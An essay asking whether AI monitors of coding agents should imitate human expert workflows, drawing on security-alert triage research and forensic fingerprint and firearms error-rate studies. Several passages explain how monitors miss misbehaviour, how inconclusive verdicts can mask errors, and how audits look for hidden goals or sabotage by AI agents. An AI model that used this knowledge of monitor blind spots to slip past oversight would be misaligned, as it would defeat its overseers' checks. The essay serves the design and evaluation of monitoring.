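# Should AI monitors copy human expert workflows whose error rates are unknown?

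## What does it mean for an AI monitor to copy an expert's workflow?

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines another AI system's actions, outputs or reasoning and reports whether something is wrong. Developers build monitors because AI agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and use other software on their own, produce more activity than people can read. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI runs on its own coding agents. After each session ends, a language model reads the agent's tool use and internal reasoning and looks for behaviour that does not fit the user's intent or the company's security rules. Suspicious cases go to a human reviewer.

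Developers have to decide how a monitor should get from logs to a conclusion, and the obvious place to start is the workflow of people who already do similar work, such as security analysts and auditors. A workflow is the ordered steps from receiving a case to reporting a conclusion, including what the expert is told and who checks the result. A monitor is imitation-based if developers use what human experts do to train, instruct, or grade it.

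A profession can rely on a procedure for decades before anyone finds out how often it gives the wrong answer. In forensic science, for example, courts accepted fingerprint and firearm comparisons for most of the twentieth century, but researchers did not run large tests of examiners on cases with known answers until the twenty-first.

### Why developers want a monitor to work as an expert would

Some of the most detailed accounts of this kind of copying come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intruders. Detection software raises alerts, and an analyst investigates each one and either closes it as harmless or escalates it. Automating the analyst's job is very similar to building an AI monitor, since both involve reading records to decide whether something bad happened, and in both cases usually nothing did. An automated analyst is not quite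 an AI monitor, because it mostly watches people and ordinary computers.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent fourteen months inside a university's centre, where two of them worked shifts as analysts. They built an agent, the Companion, that "follows the same workflow the analysts are asked to follow". It checks the reputation of the outside address in the alert, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted that address, traces the machine to an owner, and drafts a report in the centre's usual format.

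Analysts have to sign the closing report and answer for it, and its format mattered a great deal to them. Early drafts gave the results of each lookup as text, which analysts would not accept even though it was correct. The researchers then had the Companion attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, as analysts do in their own reports. Analysts had brought it three tickets in the first four weeks, and they brought it 105 in the next two months. The increase is good evidence that people trust work laid out the way they would lay it out themselves, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

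Anthropic had a different reason in 2025, when it built three agents to carry out alignment audits, which are systematic searches for bad tendencies in a model, such as a hidden goal. Audits take a lot of researchers' time, expert auditors are scarce, and a person who has solved a practice case cannot attempt it afresh. One agent runs open-ended investigations of a model, one builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and one holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. Anthropic describes them as "consistent, replicable proxies for human auditors", but says they sometimes fail in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit with a person still involved, working together with an auditing agent.

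### Four kinds of copying

A developer can copy experts in at least four ways, and they carry over different things.

The simplest way to copy an expert's workflow is to train a model on experts' verdicts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system trained this way at the security company Sophos. For each new alert, the system computes how often analysts chose to investigate alerts of the same category, or alerts involving the same user or machine, over the last day, week and month. A classifier uses those rates and a few other features to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the new alert, and the system closes the alert if that probability is low enough. The system has no information about why analysts made their decisions.

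Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, also trained on verdicts, using 388,336 of them, but their model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model generates this reasoning itself rather than copying an analyst's, and training favours reasoning that ends in the human's label. When the model's answer didn't match the human's label, the researchers gave it the label, had it write an argument for that label, and kept the argument only if a second model judged that it read like independent analysis. If the label was wrong, this procedure produces a convincing argument for the wrong answer.

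Training on experts' worked steps needs richer records. For Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, the raw material is several thousand real investigations, each with the original data, the analyst's actions, the queries and their results, the intermediate reasoning and the final decision. A model trained on such records could learn where analysts look first and when they stop looking, as well as what they conclude. (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest something similar for the people who oversee AI: train models on the habits of the most successful judges.)

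A developer can also skip training and give the model the experts' written procedure. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center*, a paper on an early version of the Companion, prints the instructions that Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) wrote after working as entry-level analysts. The steps are to determine the risk, identify the device and its user, and write the report. The instructions also warn against relying too heavily on VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines. The agent made that error on one ticket. An alert reported a possible attack on a database, and the agent concluded that the traffic was malicious because VirusTotal had detections. An analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name.

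Copying a written procedure can lose experts' good judgment as easily as their bad habits, because experts don't write down everything they use to make decisions. In the later study, the Companion returned "uncertain" on fifteen alerts about one kind of network tunnel. Analysts closed all fifteen as harmless because they knew that students on a university network routinely set up such tunnels. Banstola and colleagues call this knowledge "a base rate that lives in the analyst's head".

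Finally, a developer can grade the model by its agreement with experts, however the model was built. Khanna and colleagues do this during training. The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer is in the right format and matches the human label, and 0 otherwise. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) shows why high agreement can be hard to interpret. Across 74,909 events, a single feature, the category that the logging software had assigned to the event, predicted analysts' verdicts almost perfectly (0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers confirmed that their own code had not learned the feature from verdicts, but they could not rule out that past verdicts had shaped the software's categories. If so, the feature "may encode institutional biases", and analysts' old decisions would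 be helping to predict their new ones.

In practice, an AI monitor can copy an expert's steps without being scored against the expert's judgments. Anthropic's agents follow human auditing workflows, but Anthropic scored them on whether they found behaviours that researchers had planted, not on whether human auditors agreed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) does much the same for security alerts. Its agents gather evidence as an analyst would, and its benchmark draws on records of annotated attacks.

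### The error measures

Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, known independently of the judgment under test. It may be hard to get. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, simply assumes that an AI system's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even where no human judge can see it at the time. The other measures all depend on having it. Suppose that a monitor reads 10,000 agent sessions and that something really is wrong in 100 of them (the counts are invented):

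| | Alarm | Cleared | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Nothing is wrong | 198 | 9,207 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,217 | 505 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which something is wrong, is 1%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, is 2% (198 of 9,900). The false negative rate, the share of bad cases that the monitor clears, is 10% (10 of 100). The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 29% (80 of 278), even though the monitor's error rates seem reasonable.

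The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of bad cases that set off an alarm and *f* the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If *b* rises from 1% to 10% and the monitor stays the same, the value rises from 29% to 82%. People in the field often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. Wei and colleagues cite "false-positive rates approaching 99%" for security alerts, which refers to the share of alerts that are false. That means a positive predictive value near 1%, but it doesn't show how often harmless activity sets off an alert. UK AISI points out that a low base rate also affects human auditors, who will struggle to keep paying attention when nearly all the cases they see are harmless.

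Error rates depend heavily on how one counts inconclusive results. Counting the ten inconclusive bad cases as misses doubles the false negative rate to 20%, and counting the 495 inconclusive harmless ones as false alarms raises the false positive rate from 2% to 7%. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes an extreme case. An investigation loop built to mimic an analyst's was run 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. With GPT-5-mini as the model, every attack run came back "malicious" and every quiet run came back "uncertain". Both error rates are zero if "uncertain" doesn't count as an error, even though the system never cleared anything.

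### Three ways an error rate can be unmeasured

Sometimes the experts' error rate is unknown because nobody has tested them. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent it tested missed 14 of 475 real attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. For comparison, it says human analysts "typically" catch 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false ones. Those ranges are estimates from "SOC operational data", which is much weaker evidence than testing analysts on the same cases.

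Some tests used unrepresentative cases. Eilertsen and colleagues used one attack scenario and an invented alert that read "Suspicious behaviour". The Companion's developers handled eight tickets with its early version and mainly measured time saved. Anthropic raises the same concern about its own tests, since planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise in real models. A false negative rate measured accurately on easy cases can still be a poor guide to the rate on hard ones.

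Sometimes the test measured only agreement with experts. The "82.6% test accuracy" that Khanna and colleagues report is the share of cases in which their model gave the analysts' label. Those labels may be wrong, so the model could be right when it disagrees with the analysts or wrong when it agrees. Turcotte and colleagues obtained their false negative rate of 1.36% by sending human analysts a sample of the alerts their system would have closed. That is a sensible check on whether the system still matches the analysts, but it can't detect mistakes the analysts would make again. The paper reports that in six months the system missed two security events outright, and both misses traced back to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

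The Companion's record is even harder to interpret. Its verdict matched the analyst's on 72 of 108 tickets, but the analysts could see its draft and chose which tickets to bring. The two directly disagreed in seven cases, with the Companion calling the alert malicious and the analyst closing it as benign. The researchers found one clear error by the Companion and attributed the other six disagreements to judgment calls. Five of those six depended on how much weight to give a clean reputation against a suspicious traffic pattern. Without an independent answer to those cases, we can't use the 72 matches to calculate an error rate for either the Companion or the analysts.

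### The argument against copying

The worry about imitation-based monitors can be put as a short argument.

1. Experts who follow the workflow err at an unknown rate.
2. A faithful copy of the workflow reproduces their judgments.
3. So the copy errs at an unknown rate, on more cases and with less variety.

When analysts work differently, one may notice what another missed. Banstola and colleagues saw analysts reach the same conclusion by different routes, some checking outside addresses first and others starting with the internal machine. A single model working through the whole queue has fewer chances to catch a missed detail, though the Companion kept some of them by letting analysts rewrite its instructions. These systems can also handle many alerts. The Sophos system handled about 3.1 million in six months and closed 61% of them, or roughly 1.9 million.

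Two kinds of research help show whether experts' error rates are really unknown. Black-box studies give practitioners cases with known answers and record only their conclusions, and experiments on contextual bias show that irrelevant information can change an expert's conclusion. A developer could keep the expert's steps but withhold that information, which raises the question of whether the result is still a faithful copy. Finding out whether a copy reproduces experts' judgments involves working out statistically which errors survive when a model learns from many fallible people, and testing AI judges for the same biases. The answer may well differ between a model trained on experts' verdicts and one given only the manual.

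A developer can measure a monitor's error rate by testing it on cases with known answers, even if nobody has measured the error rates of the experts it copies. The monitor's error rate therefore doesn't have to be unknown just because the experts' error rates are. Even if the argument from unknown expert error rates holds, it counts against copying only where another way of building a monitor has a better-known or lower error rate.

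## How often are forensic experts wrong when the answer is known?

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 193 people. Eight weeks later the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a man from Oregon, because its fingerprint unit had wrongly matched him to a print connected with the attacks. An official investigation found that he had nothing to do with the bombings, and the FBI apologised publicly.

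According to *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (US National Institute of Justice, 2022), the FBI then suspended work, spent two years reviewing old cases, and set up an international committee to examine the mistake. It also asked an internal committee whether the science behind fingerprint comparison was sound, and in 2006 that committee recommended black-box testing. In 2011 the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research company, published the first large study of this kind, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues).

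### How a black-box study works

The fingerprint and firearms studies follow roughly the same steps.

1. Researchers collect material whose source they know. They take prints from known fingers, or they fire guns themselves and keep the bullets and cartridge cases.
2. They put the material into pairs, some from the same source and some from different sources. The choice of non-matching pairs matters a great deal, because two unrelated prints may look nothing alike. Ulery and colleagues searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the ones in their test.
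3. They give each examiner a random selection of pairs. Some samples have no match in the set, so an examiner can't find matches by process of elimination.
4. They hide the answers from the examiners, and hide the examiners' identities from whoever scores the results.
5. The examiner reports one of a few conclusions. For fingerprints these are "no value" (the print is too poor to use), identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) and inconclusive. Firearms examiners say "elimination" instead of "exclusion".
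6. The researchers compare the conclusions with the ground truth and count the errors. Some studies then send the same pairs out again, either to the same examiner or to a different one, to see whether the conclusion changes.

These tests usually leave out verification by a second examiner, which professional guidelines require of fingerprint laboratories for every identification, though not every exclusion. Most published error rates therefore describe one examiner working alone. The whole workflow, which a developer might copy, has a different, probably lower, error rate.

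### Fingerprints

Ulery and colleagues gave 169 working fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had a latent print, the often small or smudged kind that people leave on objects, and a print taken from a known finger under controlled conditions. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224.

In 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, examiners declared a match six times, a false positive rate of 0.1%. In 5,969 comparisons of matching pairs, they declared an exclusion 450 times, a false negative rate of 7.5%. Both rates cover only latent prints that the examiner had judged good enough to support an identification. Five people made the six false positives, and at least three of them held a professional certificate. False negatives were much more widespread. About 85% of the examiners made at least one,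 although 65% of participants said they were unaware of having made any since their training, which suggests that experts' own impressions of how often they err are less reliable than a test.

A second examiner would probably have caught all six false positives, since no two examiners made the same one. False negatives are harder to catch. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of the matching pairs they were shown, counting pairs whose latent they found unusable in the total. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same matching pair only 0.3% of the time (5.3% of 5.3%). Ulery and colleagues estimated a higher rate from the data, 0.85%, because many examiners made errors on the same pairs. A second examiner would still catch most false negatives, but adding more examiners won't remove an error that nearly all of them make, as on one distorted pair that 15 of 18 examiners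 wrongly excluded.

The same team later gave some examiners pairs they had already judged (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*). The examiners repeated none of the four false positives but 30% of the false negatives.

Police in Miami-Dade ran the most direct test of verification, in which a second examiner checks the first examiner's conclusion. For *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) sent 80 latent prints to 109 examiners, who compared them with prints from known people. Examiners working alone had a false positive rate of 3.0% and a false negative rate of 7.5%. When second examiners checked a selection of the conclusions, the rates were 0% and 2.9%.

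The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 17 cases. Examiners working alone made 42 mistaken identifications, and Pacheco and colleagues sent 17 of these for ordinary verification. None of the second examiners agreed with the mistaken identifications, but a check that missed one mistake in ten would catch all 17 about one time in six. The remaining mistakes went to examiners who could see two earlier conclusions, and at least one was not caught.

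Many of the 42 errors appeared to be clerical rather than errors of judgment, but Pacheco and colleagues could not be certain. Why a report names the wrong person matters little to a court, but it matters more to a developer, because a program that copies examiners' judgment need not copy their clerical errors.

The FBI's newer search system covers more prints than the one Ulery and colleagues used, so it can find closer lookalikes, which might lead to more false identifications. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, using 14,224 responses from 156 examiners on 300 pairs of prints. On non-matching pairs, 0.2% of responses were false identifications, 69.8% were correct exclusions, 12.9% were inconclusive and 17.2% were "no value". On matching pairs, 62.6% were correct identifications,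 4.2% were false exclusions, 17.5% were inconclusive and 15.8% were "no value". One examiner made most of the false identifications. No two examiners made the same false identification, but examiners did reproduce 15% of the false exclusions.

The false negative rates reported in 2011 (7.5%) and more recently (4.2%) are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The 4.2% is a share of all responses, including those where the examiner judged the latent print unusable. The 2011 rate is 5.3% when calculated the same way, and a different choice of prints could easily explain the remaining difference.

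The denominator also explains why law reviews quote a false positive rate of 0.29% for the 2025 study when its abstract gives 0.2%. Dividing the false identifications by all responses on non-matching pairs gives 0.2%. Leaving out the "no value" responses gives roughly 0.24%, and also leaving out the inconclusives gives roughly 0.29%. Because 0.2% is rounded, leaving out only the "no value" responses could also give 0.29%. The examiners' responses are public, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, so a court can have the rate computed with whichever denominator suits its question.

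### What the 0.1% means

The best-known of these numbers, 0.1% and 7.5%, are shares of the pairs that examiners compared, not of the conclusions they reached. The National Institute of Justice's article misreads both. It explains the 0.1% by saying that out of every 1,000 times examiners decided that two prints came from the same source, "they were wrong only once", and it explains the 7.5% as the share of exclusions that were wrong.

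*A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019) reproduces the full table of decisions, from which the correct rates can be calculated. Examiners made 3,709 identifications, of which 6 were wrong, or 1.6 in every 1,000. They made 4,558 exclusions, of which 611 were wrong, or 13 in every 100, whereas the article gives nearly 8.

The misreading matters little for identifications here, but only because 62% of the test's comparisons were of matching pairs. If a laboratory's examiners had the same error rates but only 1% of their comparisons were of matching pairs, about 19% of their identifications would be wrong. Similarly, a larger share of a monitor's alarms will be false when the behavior it looks for is rare.

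Haber and Haber, two critics of fingerprint evidence, made this mistake too when they reported a false negative rate of 13% for the 2011 study. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues pointed out in *In response to Haber and Haber* (2014) that the 13% was apparently the share of exclusions that were wrong, not the share of matching pairs that examiners wrongly excluded.

### Firearms

A gun leaves microscopic marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires, and firearms examiners compare those marks to decide whether two items came from the same gun. The largest set of comparisons comes from a study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports how accurate 173 examiners were across 8,640 comparisons. In each one, the examiner compared an item of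 unknown origin with two items from a known gun, and all three came from guns of the same make and model. The researchers chose pistols and steel-cased ammunition that tend to produce ambiguous marks.

The study estimated false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.9% for bullets and 1.9% for cartridge cases. It counted 112 "hard errors", which are false identifications or false eliminations but not inconclusive results. Thirteen examiners made 54 of them, and the six most error-prone made 33. About 80% of the examiners made no hard errors on bullets.

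So the average rate describes few examiners, since most do better and a few do much worse. A developer who copied a randomly chosen examiner would probably get a better-than-average monitor, but might get a bad one.

### How to count an inconclusive result

The low firearms rates depend on treating "inconclusive" as an acceptable answer. Examiners gave that answer for 1,861 of the 2,842 non-matching bullet comparisons and for 288 of the 1,405 matching ones. The counts that Chumbley and colleagues published allow three different calculations for bullets:

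| Treatment of inconclusives | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.70% (20 of 2,842) | 2.9% (41 of 1,405) |
| Left out | 2.0% (20 of 981) | 3.7% (41 of 1,117) |
| Counted as errors | 66% (1,881 of 2,842) | 23% (329 of 1,405) |

(The 0.70% differs slightly from the published 0.66% because Chumbley and colleagues used a statistical model in which each examiner has his or her own error rate.)

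In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) made a similar calculation for cartridge cases and got false positive rates of 0.92% and 51.4%. They recommend publishing both extremes, as the US Food and Drug Administration advises for medical tests. They object to counting inconclusives as correct because it rewards examiners for avoiding hard decisions. An examiner who knows they are being tested can answer "inconclusive" on every hard pair and be scored as making no errors.

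There is some evidence that examiners behave differently in tests. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) cites research that found inconclusive results far more common in firearms studies than in casework. If examiners reach firm conclusions in real cases on material they would call inconclusive in a test, we can learn little from test error rates about how often those conclusions are wrong.

Hicklin and colleagues defend the inconclusive answer against Haber and Haber, who had counted every inconclusive result on a matching pair as a missed identification. Some of those prints contained so little detail that all the examiners agreed they could not make an identification, and Hicklin and colleagues say that making one anyway could be reckless. This seems right for such prints, but it does not cover all the inconclusives. In the 2011 study, 23% of decisions on matching pairs were something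 other than an identification even though at least one other examiner had correctly identified the same pair. Some of those decisions were exclusions, but in many cases one examiner saw enough to decide and another did not.

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) argues that two error rates are the wrong summary for a method with more than two possible answers. The bullet results support this. Examiners answered "inconclusive" on 65% of non-matching comparisons and 20% of matching ones, so an inconclusive result was some evidence that different guns had fired the bullets, which neither error rate reflects.

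The choice of denominator has already affected a criminal case. In *United States v. Shipp* (2019), the court noted that a firearms examiner might wrongly declare a match once in every 46 examinations, and it barred the examiner from tying the recovered bullet fragment and shell casing to one particular gun. The court relied on an earlier Ames study, in which examiners made 22 false identifications, 1,421 correct eliminations and 735 inconclusive decisions on non-matching pairs. Dividing the errors by all these comparisons gives 1 in 99. A 2016 report by the president's science advisers, whose table Cuellar reprints, left out the inconclusives, which gives 1 in 66. The court's 1 in 46 is the upper end of the statistical uncertainty around the 1 in 66 estimate.

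How to count an AI monitor's inconclusive results depends on what happens next. If the agent carries on, an inconclusive result on a bad session is a miss. If the session goes to a human reviewer, it takes the reviewer's time, but the reviewer may still catch the problem.

### Who took the tests, and who didn't finish

The people who take these tests are volunteers or, in a few cases, employees whose managers told them to take part. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, argue that the results are therefore an unreliable guide to the whole profession. The FBI/Ames study accepted only members of the firearms examiners' professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the US. Khan and Carriquiry looked up the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a database of court materials, and only 38% were both current members of the association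 and public employees. They acknowledge that these 60 experts aren't a random sample either. Still, courts use the FBI/Ames study to assess testimony from people who could not have taken part in it, and examiners in unaccredited laboratories may well make more errors.

Hicklin and colleagues reply that nobody has a list of all the fingerprint examiners in the United States from which to draw a random sample. Casework and procedures also differ so much between agencies that no single study could represent them all. Khan and Carriquiry accept that the population is hard to define but point out that researchers could at least sample randomly from professional associations' membership lists instead of relying on volunteers.

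Many volunteers also drop out or leave comparisons undone. About a third of the people who enrolled in the 2011 fingerprint study contributed nothing to its results. In the FBI/Ames study, at least 32% of volunteers returned nothing, and Khan and Carriquiry estimate that the rest left about 35% of their assigned comparisons undone. Published error rates normally exclude the missing answers, which is justified only if people would have done as well on the comparisons they skipped as on the ones they completed.

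Khan and Carriquiry checked this assumption using public data from a palm-print study. Examiners who worked in unaccredited laboratories or outside the United States were more likely than others to leave over half of their comparisons blank. The palm-print study had linked both characteristics to higher error rates. It had also linked two other characteristics to errors, but Khan and Carriquiry found no such pattern of blanks for those. This is fairly weak evidence that the missing answers would have been worse than the recorded ones.

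They then ran a simulation to see how much missing answers could change the error rate. They simulated 173 examiners with 20 bullet comparisons each, made ten of them very error-prone, and removed about 18% of the answers, including 87% of the wrong ones. The false positive rate was 0.7% in the remaining answers, the same as in the FBI/Ames study, but 3.6% in all the answers, including the removed ones.

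The simulation shows only what could happen. The FBI/Ames team later released some of its data, in which Khan and Carriquiry report a different pattern. Everyone who made a false positive had finished all their comparisons, and everyone else had finished either all or exactly half. That looks more like people returning one of two packets than skipping hard items. It also fits Chumbley and colleagues' explanation that some volunteers withdrew early because the study took too much time. We still don't know how the people who left would have performed.

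### How uncertain the rates are

The cartridge-case comparisons in the FBI/Ames study used a small sample of 37 guns, and some were much harder to judge than others. Among 27 Beretta pistols of the same model, examiners correctly eliminated between 26% and 86% of non-matching comparisons, depending on the pistol. Cuellar and colleagues argue that the published uncertainty range for the false positive rate, 0.55% to 1.57%, is too narrow because it ignores this variation. They calculate that the range extends to at least 18%.

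That doesn't mean 18% is likely. The calculation allows for an uncommon kind of gun whose marks nearly everyone misjudges, which a study of only 37 guns could easily miss. Hendricks and Neumann reached a similar but milder conclusion for fingerprints when they reanalysed the 2011 study using a method that accounts for the same examiners and prints appearing repeatedly. Their estimated error rates generally agreed with the original ones, but the ranges around them were much wider.

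Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 firearms studies and concluded that problems like these were so serious that the error rates of firearms examiners "remain unknown". Chin, Growns and colleagues respond in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that the review can also be read as dismissing flawed studies almost entirely. Dismissing them would go too far. Although the studies can't give a court one rate that applies to every examiner and every gun, they do show that examiners do far better than guesswork, that a few people make a large share of the errors, and that some material misleads many examiners.

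### Eliminations get less scrutiny

Both professions worry more about false positives than false negatives, because a false identification can help convict an innocent person. Research has also focused on false positives. Cuellar reviewed the 28 firearms studies and found that only 45% reported both error rates. A false positive rate is of little use without the false negative rate, since an examiner who eliminated every pair would never make a false identification.

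A wrong elimination can also incriminate someone. Suppose police have three guns and believe one of them fired a bullet. If an examiner eliminates two, the third appears to be the source, although nobody has matched it to the bullet. If the examiner wrongly eliminated the gun that fired the bullet, or if that gun was never among the three, suspicion falls on the wrong owner.

Cuellar cites results that should make examiners less confident in eliminations based on class characteristics, the design features that all guns of a certain type share. Many examiners regard some eliminations, especially these, as too obvious to need testing. In one study, 29 of 67 participants failed to eliminate a pair that the researchers had designed to have different class characteristics. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners attributed about a third of their eliminations to class characteristics, although every comparison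 involved guns of the same make and model.

Most of the eliminations in that study were nevertheless correct, because different guns had fired the items. In a black-box study, a correct conclusion gets full credit even when the examiner's reason for it is false. That is acceptable for measuring accuracy, but a developer who trains a monitor on examiners' written reasons as well as their conclusions would teach it some false reasons that happened to lead to correct conclusions.

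The priority on avoiding false positives may also suit a monitor badly. Clearing a session is equivalent to an elimination, and a monitor clears far more sessions than it flags. A workflow that tolerates a false negative rate of 7.5% to keep false positives near 0.1% reflects a criminal court's view of which mistake is worse. Someone watching for sabotage by an AI agent could reasonably accept more false positives to get fewer false negatives.

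### The examiners' reply

The researchers who ran the tests say that the tests were harder than ordinary casework. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), the journal version of the FBI/Ames results, lists difficulties including steel ammunition, gaps of up to 850 shots between compared items, the lack of a second examiner, and participants' inability to examine the gun or fire it again. Chumbley and colleagues suggest that the measured error rates may therefore be an upper bound on the rates in casework.

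Other features of the tests could make error rates look lower than they are in casework. The participants had volunteered, came from accredited laboratories, and knew that someone would check their answers. A laboratory can avoid the last problem by slipping test items into casework without telling its examiners. Real evidence can also be in worse condition than the test items. Cuellar and colleagues found no black-box study that reported using damaged or corroded guns, and *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test examiners on damaged bullets. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so the claim of an upper bound is a guess.

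In the 2011 fingerprint study, 85% of participants said the comparisons were about as difficult as their casework. But four of the five latent prints that led to false positives came from galvanised metal treated with a particular powder, and several examiners told the researchers they had never seen prints like that. A laboratory's false positive rate might be higher than 0.1% if it often handles such prints, or lower if it never does.

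Firearms examiners complained most about the procedures they could not use. One wrote that a cast of the barrel and a quick look would have settled whether some marks came from the individual gun or from the tool used to make a whole batch of guns. Another was confident that two items came from different guns but hesitated to report an elimination, because the examiner could not tell whether they had been fired one shot apart or 5,000. Some laboratories forbid eliminations without such information.

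These complaints explain much of the high number of inconclusive answers on non-matching comparisons. They do less to explain the false identifications, since examiners who lacked information could have answered "inconclusive". They also show that the study tested a reduced version of the examiners' workflow, without the gun, the case history or a colleague's review. Some of what the researchers removed was useful evidence about the marks. Other case information may have no bearing on the marks but still affect the conclusion, and examiners may not be able to tell how much they rely on it. "This study has really made me evaluate how 'external information' influences my opinions," one participant wrote, adding that it mattered when choosing between elimination and inconclusive, but not when making an identification.

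## How far does irrelevant information change experts' conclusions?

Contextual bias is a change in an expert's conclusion caused by information that is irrelevant to the evidence. The firearms examiner who noticed that "external information" influenced some conclusions could not tell how much. Psychologists can measure the influence by giving examiners the same evidence with different information about the case.

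### What counts as irrelevant

A confession has an obvious bearing on whether a suspect is guilty, so it may seem odd to call it irrelevant. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, explains why with a test based on probability. Let *E* be what the examiner observes in the two items, *H* the proposition that they have the same source, and *A* the proposition that they have different sources. A piece of information *I* is irrelevant to the examiner's task if both of these are true:

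*p*(*E* | *H*, *I*) = *p*(*E* | *H*) and *p*(*E* | *A*, *I*) = *p*(*E* | *A*)

That is, learning *I* doesn't change how probable these observations are if the items share a source, or how probable they are if the items don't. If it changes either probability, *I* is task-relevant.

Suppose that a latent print looks like the suspect's print except for some stretched ridges. In this invented example, an examiner would see this in 2% of comparisons of the same finger and 0.1% of comparisons of different fingers. The likelihood ratio is then 20, meaning the observations are 20 times as probable if the prints share a source. The shape of the surface is task-relevant because it can change this ratio. If the examiner learns that the print came from a curved bottle, the stretching is less surprising, and the 2% might become 20%. The likelihood ratio would then rise to 200 if the other probability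 stayed the same.

Now suppose the examiner learns instead that the suspect confessed. Whoever left the print, its ridges look the same whether or not the suspect confessed, so the likelihood ratio is still 20. But the confession raises the odds before anyone compares the prints, perhaps from 1:4 to 4:1. Multiplying by 20 gives final odds of 5:1 without the confession and 80:1 with it. The confession is a good reason to believe that the suspect left the print, but the examiner didn't learn about it from the print.

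By this test, some of the information that the firearms examiners lacked in the FBI/Ames study was relevant. The number of shots a gun fires between two bullets affects how different their marks should look.

The test also works for an AI monitor if *H* means that the agent did something wrong and *E* is its log. A user's request to delete a folder is task-relevant because it makes a deletion far more likely in a harmless session. A report that the same model misbehaved last week may only raise the odds that the agent did something wrong. The report becomes task-relevant if it describes how the model misbehaved, because that helps predict what a bad log would look like.

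Forensic examiners often receive irrelevant information. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) cites research in which fingerprint examiners learned about the suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

One early experiment gave five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each had matched years before. The researchers told them that the prints came from the Mayfield case, which suggested that the prints did not match. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that only one examiner still called them a match, while three said they didn't match and one couldn't decide.

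That hint was extreme, and there was no comparison group. Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, tried more ordinary hints on six examiners who each had at least five years' experience with latent prints. Each examiner received eight pairs of prints from their own past casework, four they had identified as matches and four they had excluded. The examiners didn't know they had seen the prints before. Half the pairs came with no case information, and the rest came with a hint that the earlier conclusion was wrong, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

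The examiners changed four of their 24 conclusions when they had a hint, which is the 17% that later papers quote. They also changed two of 24 when they had none:

| | Earlier identifications changed | Earlier exclusions changed |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the case | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Hint that the earlier conclusion was wrong | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The difference between four changes and two is weak evidence. If six changes were spread at random across the 48 trials, there would be about a one in three chance that at least four were in the trials with hints. Examiners also change their minds without prompting. Thompson cites a study in which they reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time when they saw the same prints again.

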